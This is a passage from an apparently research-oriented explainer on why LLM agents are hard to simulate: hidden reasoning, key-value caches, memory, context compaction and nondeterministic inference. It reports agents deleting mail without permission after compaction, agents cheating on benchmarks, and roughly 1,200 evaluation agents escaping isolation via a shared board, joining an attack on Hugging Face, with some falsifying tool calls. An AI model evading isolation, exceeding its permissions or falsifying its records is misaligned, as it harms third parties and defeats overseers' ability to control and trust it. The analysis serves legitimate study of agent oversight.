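Say that 60% of agents with this visible record are bargaining and 40% are preparing to switch. The bargainers eventually accept the supplier's offer 90% of the time and the switchers 20% of the time. Someone who can see only the log should forecast acceptance with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%, and a guess of "accept" will be right 62% of the time. Someone who can read the plan will guess "accept" for the bargainers and "reject" for the switchers, and will be right in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86% of cases.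 (All these figures are invented.)

Ideas the agent has rejected can matter as much as its plans. At step 20, the agent might suspect that the supplier's valves are refurbished, check a certificate and conclude that they are new. The visible record contains only the certificate lookup. A simulated agent that resumes from this record may develop the same suspicion and spend several steps investigating it.

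In the notation used earlier, each response G_k consists of hidden reasoning H_k followed by a visible part V_k. An outsider with a complete visible record knows every earlier V and every tool result but none of the H's. The right forecast for the next visible action averages over all the reasoning that could have produced the record:

P(V_k | visible record) = Σ_h P(h | visible record) · M(V_k | C_k with reasoning h)

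Here h is one possible version of all the reasoning before step k, and M is the model's distribution over responses, as before. Running the model on only the visible record is different because it gives the model a context with no earlier reasoning, a situation the real agent was never in.

An outsider with the record could approximate the average. At each step, they would have the model generate new reasoning and an action, repeating until the action matched the recorded one, and then supply the recorded tool result. If the model picked the recorded action half the time, a 60-step episode would take about 120 responses. Repeating the procedure would yield a range of plausible plans. The method would work poorly for actions that contain free text, such as emails, because the model might never write the same text twice. The supplier also couldn't use it, because it doesn't have the record.

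Even the raw reasoning would not reveal everything. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that models can do computation that matters to their answers but leaves no readable trace in the text.

### What happens when earlier reasoning is missing

The companies say that agents do worse without their previous reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* recommends giving a model access to this reasoning for the best results, although the guide also promotes the interface that makes this possible. Google warns that performance may degrade if a customer leaves out the encrypted blocks where they are optional. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says that Gemini 3 has stricter checks because the blocks improve performance when the model calls tools.

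These statements concern the quality of an agent's work, but simulating the agent requires predicting individual outcomes. Suppose that an agent completes 70% of a set of tasks with its earlier reasoning and 66% without it. The two versions could have different outcomes on as few as 4% of the tasks, or on as many as 64% if they never failed the same task. A test of prediction would have to compare the two versions task by task, and compare each with a second run of itself.

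Simulators can also lose the reasoning by accident. On GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI removes a reasoning block if anyone has edited or inserted text before it. OpenAI's guide gives the example of rewriting an earlier tool result. Claude Fable 5.1 has a similar check. Anthropic's *preserved thinking* explains that the service rejects a request with such edits unless the customer chooses to have the affected blocks dropped, in which case the response lists them.

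This affects several of the replay methods described earlier. Chawla and Koul's recorder deletes secrets such as passwords before it saves an episode, and each deletion counts as an edit. If someone continued such a recording with GPT-6.2, the model would lose all its reasoning from after the password first appeared. Changing the rival's quote at step 12 while keeping the recorded steps 13 to 40 would also remove the reasoning from those later steps, so a different decision might be due to the new price or to the missing reasoning. Shah's method avoids the problem because it reruns everything after the change, and the reasoning from before the change remains valid.

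Developers can insert tool calls that Gemini never made by attaching a dummy signature, which tells Google's service to skip validation, though Google strongly discourages this. The supplier could use a dummy signature to make Gemini continue from an invented history of 40 steps. That history would contain actions but no record of the reasoning behind them.

### How unrelated text shortens reasoning

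An outsider who can't recover the earlier reasoning might hope that the model, given all the relevant facts, will still reason the same way about the final decision. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested something close to this in *Reasoning Shift*. They gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, first alone and then after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare | Correct, problem alone | Correct, after Shakespeare |
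|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |

Every model reasoned less and got fewer answers right when the irrelevant text came first. In the two models examined more closely, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard problems. On an easier set of problems, even a few hundred extra tokens cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer passages cut it by about half.

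The researchers also tried putting an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation. This produced the study's largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, when Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so shorter reasoning doesn't always mean worse answers. Kimi K2 Thinking, however, reasoned slightly longer on the olympiad problems in this set-up.

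In the traces that Rodionov and colleagues read, the model briefly noted that the extra text was irrelevant and moved on, so the text did not seem to confuse it. Most of the reasoning it cut was checking. Adding the Shakespeare passage shortened Qwen3-32B's reasoning before its first candidate answer by 12% and its reasoning after that answer by 36%.

A further experiment separated the effect of the surrounding text from that of the reasoning. The researchers took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. With no irrelevant text in the context, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, it did so in 46% of cases, and it used words such as "wait" and "but" about half as often. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the irrelevant text alone must have made the model more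 likely to stop.

The supplier's short simulation may therefore be more careful than the manufacturer's real agent. The real agent decides with about 95,000 tokens in its context, much of which it will never use. A simulated agent with a 5,000-token brief is likely to reason for longer and check its work more often. It might notice that the rival's quote excludes shipping when the real agent overlooks this, leading the supplier to predict a better decision than the real agent makes. Leaving out tool results that an agent never refers to could have the same effect, even though Park and colleagues' figures might seem to justify it.

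However, the study used mathematics problems preceded by Shakespeare, which are very different from purchasing tasks. Most of the text an agent gathers is at least loosely related to its task, and the study doesn't show how much such text would shorten the reasoning.

Rodionov and colleagues could restart a model in the middle of its reasoning because they had the raw text. A customer of a recent Claude model can only resample a whole response. The reasoning is encrypted, and since Claude 4.6 Anthropic has rejected requests that supply the beginning of a response for the model to finish.

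### The key-value cache

During an episode, the server running the model also stores many numbers in what is called the key-value cache. In most cases the cache holds no information beyond what is in the text, though it looks like another kind of hidden state.

When a language model of the usual design (a transformer) processes a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for that token, a key k and a value v. To process a later token t, the layer computes a query q_t, compares it with the keys of all the tokens so far, and takes a weighted average of their values:

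a_t = Σ_{j≤t} w_{tj} v_j, where w_{tj} = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ_{i≤t} exp(q_t · k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of each key. Tokens whose keys match the query well get more weight, which is how a price from step 12 can influence the response at step 61. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the server stores them instead of recalculating them for each new token.

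The cache can be far larger than the tokens it is computed from. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token at 2 bytes per number, would need 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes per token. The purchasing agent's 95,000 tokens would need about 23 gigabytes of cache, while the tokens themselves, at 4 bytes each, take up 380 kilobytes.

The cache is computed entirely from the tokens and the weights. An insider who has both, including the reasoning tokens, can delete the 23-gigabyte cache and rebuild it, apart from small numerical errors, by running the text through the model again. An outsider who lacks the weights or part of the text can't rebuild it. When a customer returns an encrypted block of reasoning, the server can rebuild the cache, but the customer still can't read the block.

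There are some exceptions, where the weights and the current text are not enough:

- Some serving software saves memory by deleting the cache entries of old tokens. The entries that remain were computed while the deleted text was still there, so they can carry traces of it. Rebuilding them requires the original text and the rule for deleting entries.
- Images and audio enter the model as lists of numbers rather than as words, so the insider needs the original files. The same applies to soft tokens, such as those of He and colleagues, which replace a stretch of text with learned numbers.
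- A server may store the cache at reduced precision. An insider who rebuilds it at full precision will get slightly different numbers, and may get a different next token.
- Some experimental models reason by passing lists of numbers from one step to the next without turning them into tokens. A log of the text would contain none of that reasoning, and the insider would have to repeat the whole computation from the original input.

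## Stored memory, summarised context and shared files

The purchasing agent uses one of its 60 tool calls to open its notes from last year's negotiation. A complete record of this year's episode would include the text of those notes, but not the events that led the agent to write them. Agents can also lose text partway through an episode, when the program replaces a long context with a summary, and they can read files that other agents are changing.

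### How persistent memory works

Persistent memory is usually a set of files or a database, with rules for writing to it and reading from it. A write can happen when the user asks the agent to remember something, when the model decides to save a note, or when the program stores a record at the end of a task. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) framework for testing agents, adds another trigger. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, before Inspect shortens the context of an agent with a memory tool, it by default warns the model to save content to memory.

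A stored entry may be a full record of an earlier task or a short note such as "Supplier cut its price 6% after we mentioned a rival." If the model wrote the note, both the choice of what to save and the wording came from sampling. A second run of the same negotiation might have produced a different note, or none.

The simplest way to retrieve memory is to load it at the start of every episode. Claude Code keeps notes from earlier sessions, and Anthropic says it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them into the context. In English text, 25 kilobytes is about 6,000 tokens. Notes past that limit have no effect unless the agent opens the file.

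Larger memories often use similarity search. Software converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the agent's query, and returns the entries whose lists are closest to the query's. A common measure of closeness is

sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

where q is the query's list and m is an entry's. Suppose the program returns only the best match, and two notes about the supplier score 0.81 and 0.80. If the model words its query slightly differently, the other note may come first, and the agent will read that one instead.

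The retrieved text enters the context either as part of the opening instructions or as a tool result.

### Memories from episodes the outsider has never heard of

The supplier took part in last year's negotiation, so it could reasonably guess what the agent wrote about it. But the agent may also have a note from talks with an unrelated firm, which the supplier has no reason to suspect exists. If that note says "Sellers who open with a round number usually accept 5% less," it could lead the agent to reject $42 and ask for $39.90.

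The manufacturer can read the memory, but it has to restore the version the agent had at the time. If it reruns the episode a month later with the current memory, the agent may find a note reading "Accepted $42 from this supplier in October." The rerun would then probably match the original decision, but only because the agent had read about that decision in the note.

### How stored experience changes behaviour

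*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) varied the rules for adding and deleting memory records in three agents, each with a different task. When a retrieved record resembled the current task, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, a tendency the paper calls experience-following. If the stored output is wrong, the agent repeats the error and may then save it again. Experience-following also causes problems when the old case resembles the new one only superficially. Adding records selectively and deleting poor ones improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over simpler rules.

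Experience-following should make an agent easier to predict for anyone who can read its memory and look up what it did last time, but it makes the agent harder to predict for the supplier, whose rented copy of the model starts with no memory.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change themselves through experience and found that safety alignment degraded in some of them as memory accumulated. This happened even in agents built on top models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models may behave differently. Still, an auditor who tests a fresh copy of an agent can't assume the results apply to a copy that has been saving notes for six months.

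Some memory systems also rewrite old entries to save space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which, for 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, this rewriting kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on its use. The purchasing agent's memory might start with "The supplier's salesman says the valves are certified; check before relying on this" and end with "The valves are certified." An outsider who had read the salesman's original message would wrongly expect the agent to check the certificate.

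### How compaction works

Compaction replaces a long context with a shorter one so that the agent can go on. In the usual form, the program or the server counts the tokens in the context. Once they pass a threshold, a model receives the history with an instruction to summarise it, and the agent continues from the summary. In the earlier notation, the context no longer grows by adding G_k and R_k. Instead,

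S ~ M(· | C_k ⊕ q) and C_{k+1} = I ⊕ S

Here q is the instruction to summarise, S is a summary drawn from the model's distribution M, and I is whatever the program puts back unchanged, such as the system prompt. The manufacturer's $45 price cap stays in the context if the manufacturer wrote it in the system prompt, but if a buyer typed it in the request, it may stay only if the summary repeats it.

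The threshold for compaction varies between systems. Inspect's default is 90% of the maximum context. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens for Claude and a minimum of 50,000. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is a routine part of long runs, and agent programs often trigger it well before the context is full because models get worse as the context grows.

The purchasing agent has 95,000 tokens in its context when it decides, so Claude's default would never trigger compaction. With the minimum setting, compaction would happen after 30 steps, when the context reaches 5,000 + 30 × 1,500 = 50,000 tokens. The agent would then decide from a summary of the first half of the episode and the full text of the second half. The supplier cannot see which setting the manufacturer chose.

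Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says that, besides setting the threshold, customers can request a summary at any time, keep the latest turns word for word, or replace the standard summarisation prompt with their own. They can also have the summary written while the agent keeps working and swap it in when it arrives. In that case, the step at which the agent's context changes depends partly on the server's speed.

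The program can also shorten the context without a summary. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a service that clears old tool results or old reasoning by rule. Someone with the full record and the settings could reproduce the shortened context by applying the same rule, but couldn't reproduce a model-written summary this way.

### Summaries that the customer can't read

OpenAI returns the result of compaction as an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". Its guide describes the item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. As with encrypted reasoning, the customer sends the item back with later requests, but here may also delete everything that came before it. A customer that does this to save space is left with a record that starts with a block it can't read.

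When compaction is automatic, the block can also contain descriptions of tools the developer added during the conversation. The agent can still call those tools, even though the readable part of the request no longer lists them. An auditor who receives only the latest request could therefore be wrong about what the agent can do.

| Method | Who shortens the context | What the customer can read | Does the same history give the same result? |
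|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compaction | A model on OpenAI's server | Any messages kept alongside the encrypted item, but not the item | Not necessarily |
| Anthropic's threshold compaction | Claude, on Anthropic's server | The summary | Not necessarily |
| The customer's own summariser | A model the customer chooses | The summary | Not necessarily |
| Clearing by rule | Software, with no model involved | Everything that remains | Yes, with the same rule and settings |

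The agent's own program may show its user even less. *Session Compaction*, benbrandt's proposal for a protocol that connects agents to other software, says that some programs display a readable summary, some only signal when compaction starts and ends, and some receive an encrypted result.

A customer can test what an encrypted item contains by asking the model questions. OpenAI's sample code does something similar when it compacts a conversation about a trip to Kyoto and then asks which city the trip is to. The manufacturer could continue from the item several times, asking about the rival's delivery date in one branch and the price cap in another, without disturbing the real episode. The answers would give the manufacturer some idea of what the summary kept, although a model that can state a fact when asked directly may not use it when making its decision.

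### Two summaries of the same history

*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that a summary keeps what the summarising model treats as important at that moment, which may not be what the agent needs later. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) adds that models have difficulty producing summaries of predictable length and content as the context grows. Two runs with the same history can therefore continue from different summaries.

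Suppose that compaction happens after step 30. By then, the purchasing agent has learned that the supplier can deliver in February, that the rival can't deliver before May, and that the plant needs the valves by March. One run might produce this summary:

"The supplier offers 10,000 valves at $42. A rival quotes $41.50 but can't deliver before May, and the plant needs the valves by March."

Another run might produce the same summary without the last sentence. An agent that continues from the full summary accepts the supplier's offer, because paying an extra $5,000 is better than leaving the plant without valves for two months. An agent that continues from the shorter one rejects the offer because it wants to save the $5,000. Every statement in the shorter summary is true, so the agent has no sign that anything is missing. It could look up the rival's delivery times again, but it has no particular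 reason to.

If, to use an invented figure, 80% of summaries keep the sentence, two independent summaries will differ on whether they include it in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. So a manufacturer that has every token up to step 30 and reruns the compaction would get a summary that differs from the original in this way about a third of the time. It can avoid this by saving the original summary and replaying it, as it would a tool result.

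### What summaries leave out

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, used an email task to test the loss of a single sentence. They gave an agent running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 messages and asked it to suggest which ones to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The program compacted the context once, when it passed 100,000 tokens. The researchers did this 20 times and continued from each summary five times, each time with a different phrase, such as "Keep going", which made 100 sessions.

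No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted mail without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. But the summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions overall, and in 47 of them the agent deleted nothing. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, which is good evidence that the omission caused many of the deletions.

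Each summary came from a separate run with its own history, so the experiment doesn't measure how much two summaries of the same history differ. The 100 sessions also share 20 summaries, which makes the percentages less certain than they would be with 100 independent runs.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted standing instructions into long conversations and checked whether they survived compaction. On average, only 17% did. At 100,000 tokens, the conversations averaged 182 times the length of their compacted versions. Survival depended heavily on an instruction's position. With one model and prompt, in conversations with many tool calls, 36% of instructions survived when placed at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. An outsider guessing what a summary contains should therefore give more weight to recent events.

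Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much higher retention in real use. They extracted 269 requirements that users had stated in 44 Claude Code sessions, and the next summary kept 81% of them. The gap may exist partly because Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models and built many of their long conversations by joining shorter ones.

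In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that the summarising model keeps the information needed to continue the task, which rarely includes prohibitions.

Losses also build up when an agent compacts its context repeatedly. In one of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, the agent has to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarisation prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain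 why they began.

These results suggest that a short simulation will often make an agent look more obedient than it is. If the manufacturer told its agent at the start not to share the supplier's prices with competitors, that instruction would stay in the agent's context throughout an auditor's 10-step test, but the real agent may have lost it by step 40.

### When compaction makes little difference

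Salle and colleagues also measured how well agents performed on long research and programming tasks with compaction thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run on average. At the highest, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 did so no more than about twice. The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a benchmark that involves reproducing research papers.

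The researchers attribute the stable scores to the design of the tasks, in which the goal never changes and the agent's work is saved in files it can reread after compaction. The purchasing agent can similarly look up the rival's quote again in the database, but it can't recover a remark that a buyer typed at step 5 unless someone saved the conversation. A stable average is also evidence only of a statistical match, not of a single-case match.

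An agent's performance can also depend on which model writes the summary. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, summarised for GPT-5.4, the score on the research-paper benchmark fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The score fell to the same level when GPT-5.4 wrote its own summaries after its earlier reasoning had been removed. Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss in either case. The comparison covers three papers with two runs each, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a simulator that uses a smaller model to summarise, or that lacks the hidden reasoning, may simulate a noticeably weaker agent.

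### State outside any single transcript

An agent's next action can also depend on files that people and other agents are changing. Suppose the manufacturer has a second agent that plans production, and both agents use the same spreadsheet. At 2:15 the planning agent cuts the number of valves needed from 10,000 to 5,000. If the purchasing agent opens the spreadsheet at 2:10, it considers the supplier's offer for 10,000. If it opens the spreadsheet at 2:20, it looks for a smaller order. The purchasing agent's transcript would show the number it read but not why the number had changed. To predict that number, the supplier would have to simulate the planning agent as well, and get the timing right.

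This kind of shared state can become large. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate on a shared message board, although they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days the three spent at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

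The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and what they read strongly affected what they did. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. A simulation that ran one of these agents on its original task, without the board, would have left out the messages that drew it into the attack.

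No single agent's transcript would have been enough to reconstruct these events. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They found that single messages and snippets of reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes they sometimes took a while to notice.

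The records were also incomplete, even though the investigators had raw reasoning and an insider's help. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Most transcripts were missing small parts, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere. To check coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

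The investigators couldn't rerun the agents either. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query, and OpenAI told them its own researchers no longer had access to it.

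## Differences that remain when every input is the same

Suppose the manufacturer has kept everything from the purchasing episode, including the model's weights, its full reasoning, every tool reply, the stored notes and any summaries. If it gives the same model the same context and asks for the next response, that response may still differ from the recorded one, because the software that runs a model usually picks tokens at random by design, and the arithmetic that produces each token's score can come out slightly differently each time.

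### Random choices made on purpose

At any temperature above 0, two runs that start from different seeds can differ even if all their scores are identical.

The settings that control how tokens are drawn don't always work as expected. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7 and at first got identical sequences of actions in over 99% of runs. The service did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also lowered top-p, a setting that limits the draw to the most likely tokens. With top-p at 0.95, the agent took an average of 3.2 different sequences per question. Mehta also reports results for GPT-5 at three temperatures, but according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), users cannot set GPT-5's temperature, so all three sets of runs may have used the same one.

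A supplier could therefore copy every setting in the manufacturer's configuration file and still simulate an agent that is more random or less random than the real one.

### How a busy server changes the arithmetic

Repeated runs differ even at temperature 0, when the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to other customers' requests.

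These differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines shuffled and summed a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals.

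A language model's scores come from many such sums, often with thousands of terms each. Graphics processors compute them with programs called kernels, which divide the work among many cores. When the server processes many requests together, each core can take a whole sum. When it processes only a few, some cores would be idle, so a kernel may split one sum between several cores and then add the results. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

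The batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together, depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores at 2 p.m. and at 3 a.m. The difference usually doesn't affect the output. But if the two best candidates for the next token score 14.002 and 14.001, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token.

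Thinking Machines argues that variation in the order in which cores finish, which many engineers blame for these differences, plays no part when a language model generates text. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave identical results, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs. In principle, a developer could reproduce the numerical errors in the purchasing episode by recreating the requests of every customer whose work shared a batch with the agent's. Those requests are a kind of hidden state, since they can change the agent's next action without appearing in its context.

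Resuming an episode can also change the order in which numbers are added. The real purchasing agent fills its key-value cache over 60 steps, while a resumed copy may process all 95,000 tokens in a few large pieces. With ordinary kernels, the copy can get slightly different scores from identical text.

Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at token 103, where Feynman's birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 outputs and "New York City" in the other 8.

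Thinking Machines then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the terms in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The change slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the new kernels, and 42 after an improvement to one of them. The company had not put much work into speed, so further work could probably reduce the slowdown.

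Only whoever runs the server can install these kernels. The guarantee also holds for only one combination of hardware and software, and a different processor may give different numbers. A supplier that rents the model from another company would have neither the kernels nor any assurance that the processors match.

### Where two runs of an agent first differ

Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are true, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. But an equally small difference in an agent's output can lead to a different tool call.

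Bjarnason and colleagues measured how soon this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects, where automated tests check each repair. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for programming) and Devstral-2. Each model attempted every bug ten times for each combination of two agent programs and two temperatures, which makes 60,000 episodes.

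With DeepSWE-preview in the simpler of the two programs, the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 at the default temperature of 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0, counting from the end of the shared instructions. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 at its default temperature of 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. If the chance of a difference were the same at every token, DeepSWE-preview's medians would correspond to a chance of about 13% per token at the default temperature and 1.2% at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' texts all stayed identical for longer than these medians, so the timing evidently depends on the model and on what it is writing.

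One of the bug reports, from the web framework Django, was a request for a way to loop directly over the pages of a Paginator object. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent guessed the name of the relevant file and searched only there. It later failed because it inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. In the second run, the agent searched the whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the bug.

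Bjarnason and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and it doesn't prove that token 94 decided the outcome. The two runs could also have diverged at any of the thousands of later tokens. To find out, someone would have to resample many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

Mehta looked for the first action that differed between runs, rather than the first token. He ran 3,000 episodes in which Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered 100 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The questions required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the agent could search for titles, open a passage or submit an answer. Over the ten runs of each question, Llama averaged 4.2 different sequences of actions, GPT-4o 2.4 and Claude 2.0.

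Mehta reported when the runs first differed for only one model, Llama, which was the least consistent of the three. All ten runs took the same actions on 14 questions. On 59 of the other 86, or 69%, the first difference came at step 2, when the agent made its first search.

That figure does not hold for stronger models. A later version of the paper covers 200 questions and tests GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4o. Llama's runs had diverged by step 2 on about half of the questions, compared with only 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. The same version also reports that two Claude runs agreed at step 2 just 74% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with such a low rate of divergence unless the two measures define agreement differently.

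Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, likewise found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps. But his agents needed only about three tool calls even for hard tasks, and Mehta's took about five steps per question. In episodes this short, many of the first differences were bound to come early.

Lowering the temperature helped a good deal in Mehta's short episodes. The later version gives these averages for 20 questions with five runs each:

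| Model | Different action sequences at temperature 0 | At temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

An average of 1.0 means that all five runs took the same sequence of actions on every question. An outsider simulating Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a task like this could therefore remove most of the variation, but not with newer Claude models that reject the setting.

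### How different the runs become

Two runs that diverge early may still do much the same work. To compare runs in detail, Yagubyan built ten simulated tools, such as contact lookup and email, that always give the same reply to the same call. Any difference between runs therefore had to start with the model. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for 1,140 runs in all.

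He scored the choice and order of tools with

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one list of tools into the other) / (length of the longer list)

where an edit adds, removes or replaces one tool. If one run of the purchasing agent searches for quotes, checks the stock and emails the supplier, and another skips the stock check, the similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The average in Yagubyan's study was 0.87.

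The similarity score for arguments was the number of values two calls had in common, divided by the number of distinct values across both. If two emails have the same recipient and subject but different text, they share two of four distinct values and score 0.5. The average score was 0.69. Steps where two runs called different tools usually scored 0, so the average partly reflects the choice of tools. The agents' final messages to the user were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

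Vague requests made the runs less alike. With tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the argument score was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. The choice of model had a smaller effect on this score.

Agents succeeded 90% of the time where the sequence of tools was most consistent, compared with 61% elsewhere. Differences in tool arguments had no clear relation to success, but this may not hold in a negotiation. Yagubyan's simulated email tool returns a confirmation whatever the message says, whereas a real supplier would answer an email that offers $41 differently from one that offers $39.

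Research at Princeton on the reliability of agents found that they tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but carry them out in a different order.

Runs differ much more on programming tasks, where an agent can type any command. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave 50 SWE-bench Verified bugs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, with five runs per bug. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the commands in two runs ranged from 0.07 for GPT-5 to 0.32 for Gemini. The repairs were only slightly more similar, ranging from 0.13 for Claude to 0.42 for Gemini.

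The outcomes were far more stable, although Mehta seems to overstate this when he says that for almost every bug, either all five runs fixed it or none did. By his own totals, GPT-5 failed all five times on 19 bugs, so its 111 successes in 250 runs all fell on the other 31. At most 20 of those can have had five successes, which leaves at least 11 of the 50 bugs, or 22%, with mixed results. Still, anyone who had seen one run of GPT-5 could have guessed the outcome of the next one fairly well, but not its commands.

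Part of this stability comes from repeated mistakes. In one case, the correct repair was to delete a few lines that converted data to the wrong type. In all five of its runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it, and GPT-5 misread the bug report the same way. Every model failed to fix the same eight of the 50 bugs in every run.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested different models and found less agreement. In sets of five attempts by DeepSWE-preview in one agent program, at least one attempt succeeded on 52.9% of the bugs but all five succeeded on only 15.5%, so the attempts disagreed on about 37%. For Devstral-2 in the other program, the attempts disagreed on 27%. The overall success rate varied much less, with the best and worst of ten runs through the full set of bugs differing by only 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A forecaster could therefore rely on a single run to estimate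 the overall rate within a few points, but often not to predict whether a particular bug would get fixed.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not narrow these ranges, but it lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate in the simpler program from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2's rate barely changed. Simulating DeepSWE-preview at temperature 0 to get repeatable results would therefore have meant studying a noticeably weaker agent.

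All of these models are older than the ones many companies now deploy, and none of the studies includes GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, for example. The contrast between Llama and the stronger models in Mehta's work suggests that newer agents may behave more consistently across repeated runs of short tasks, but this may not hold for episodes with hundreds of steps.

### Runs with compaction

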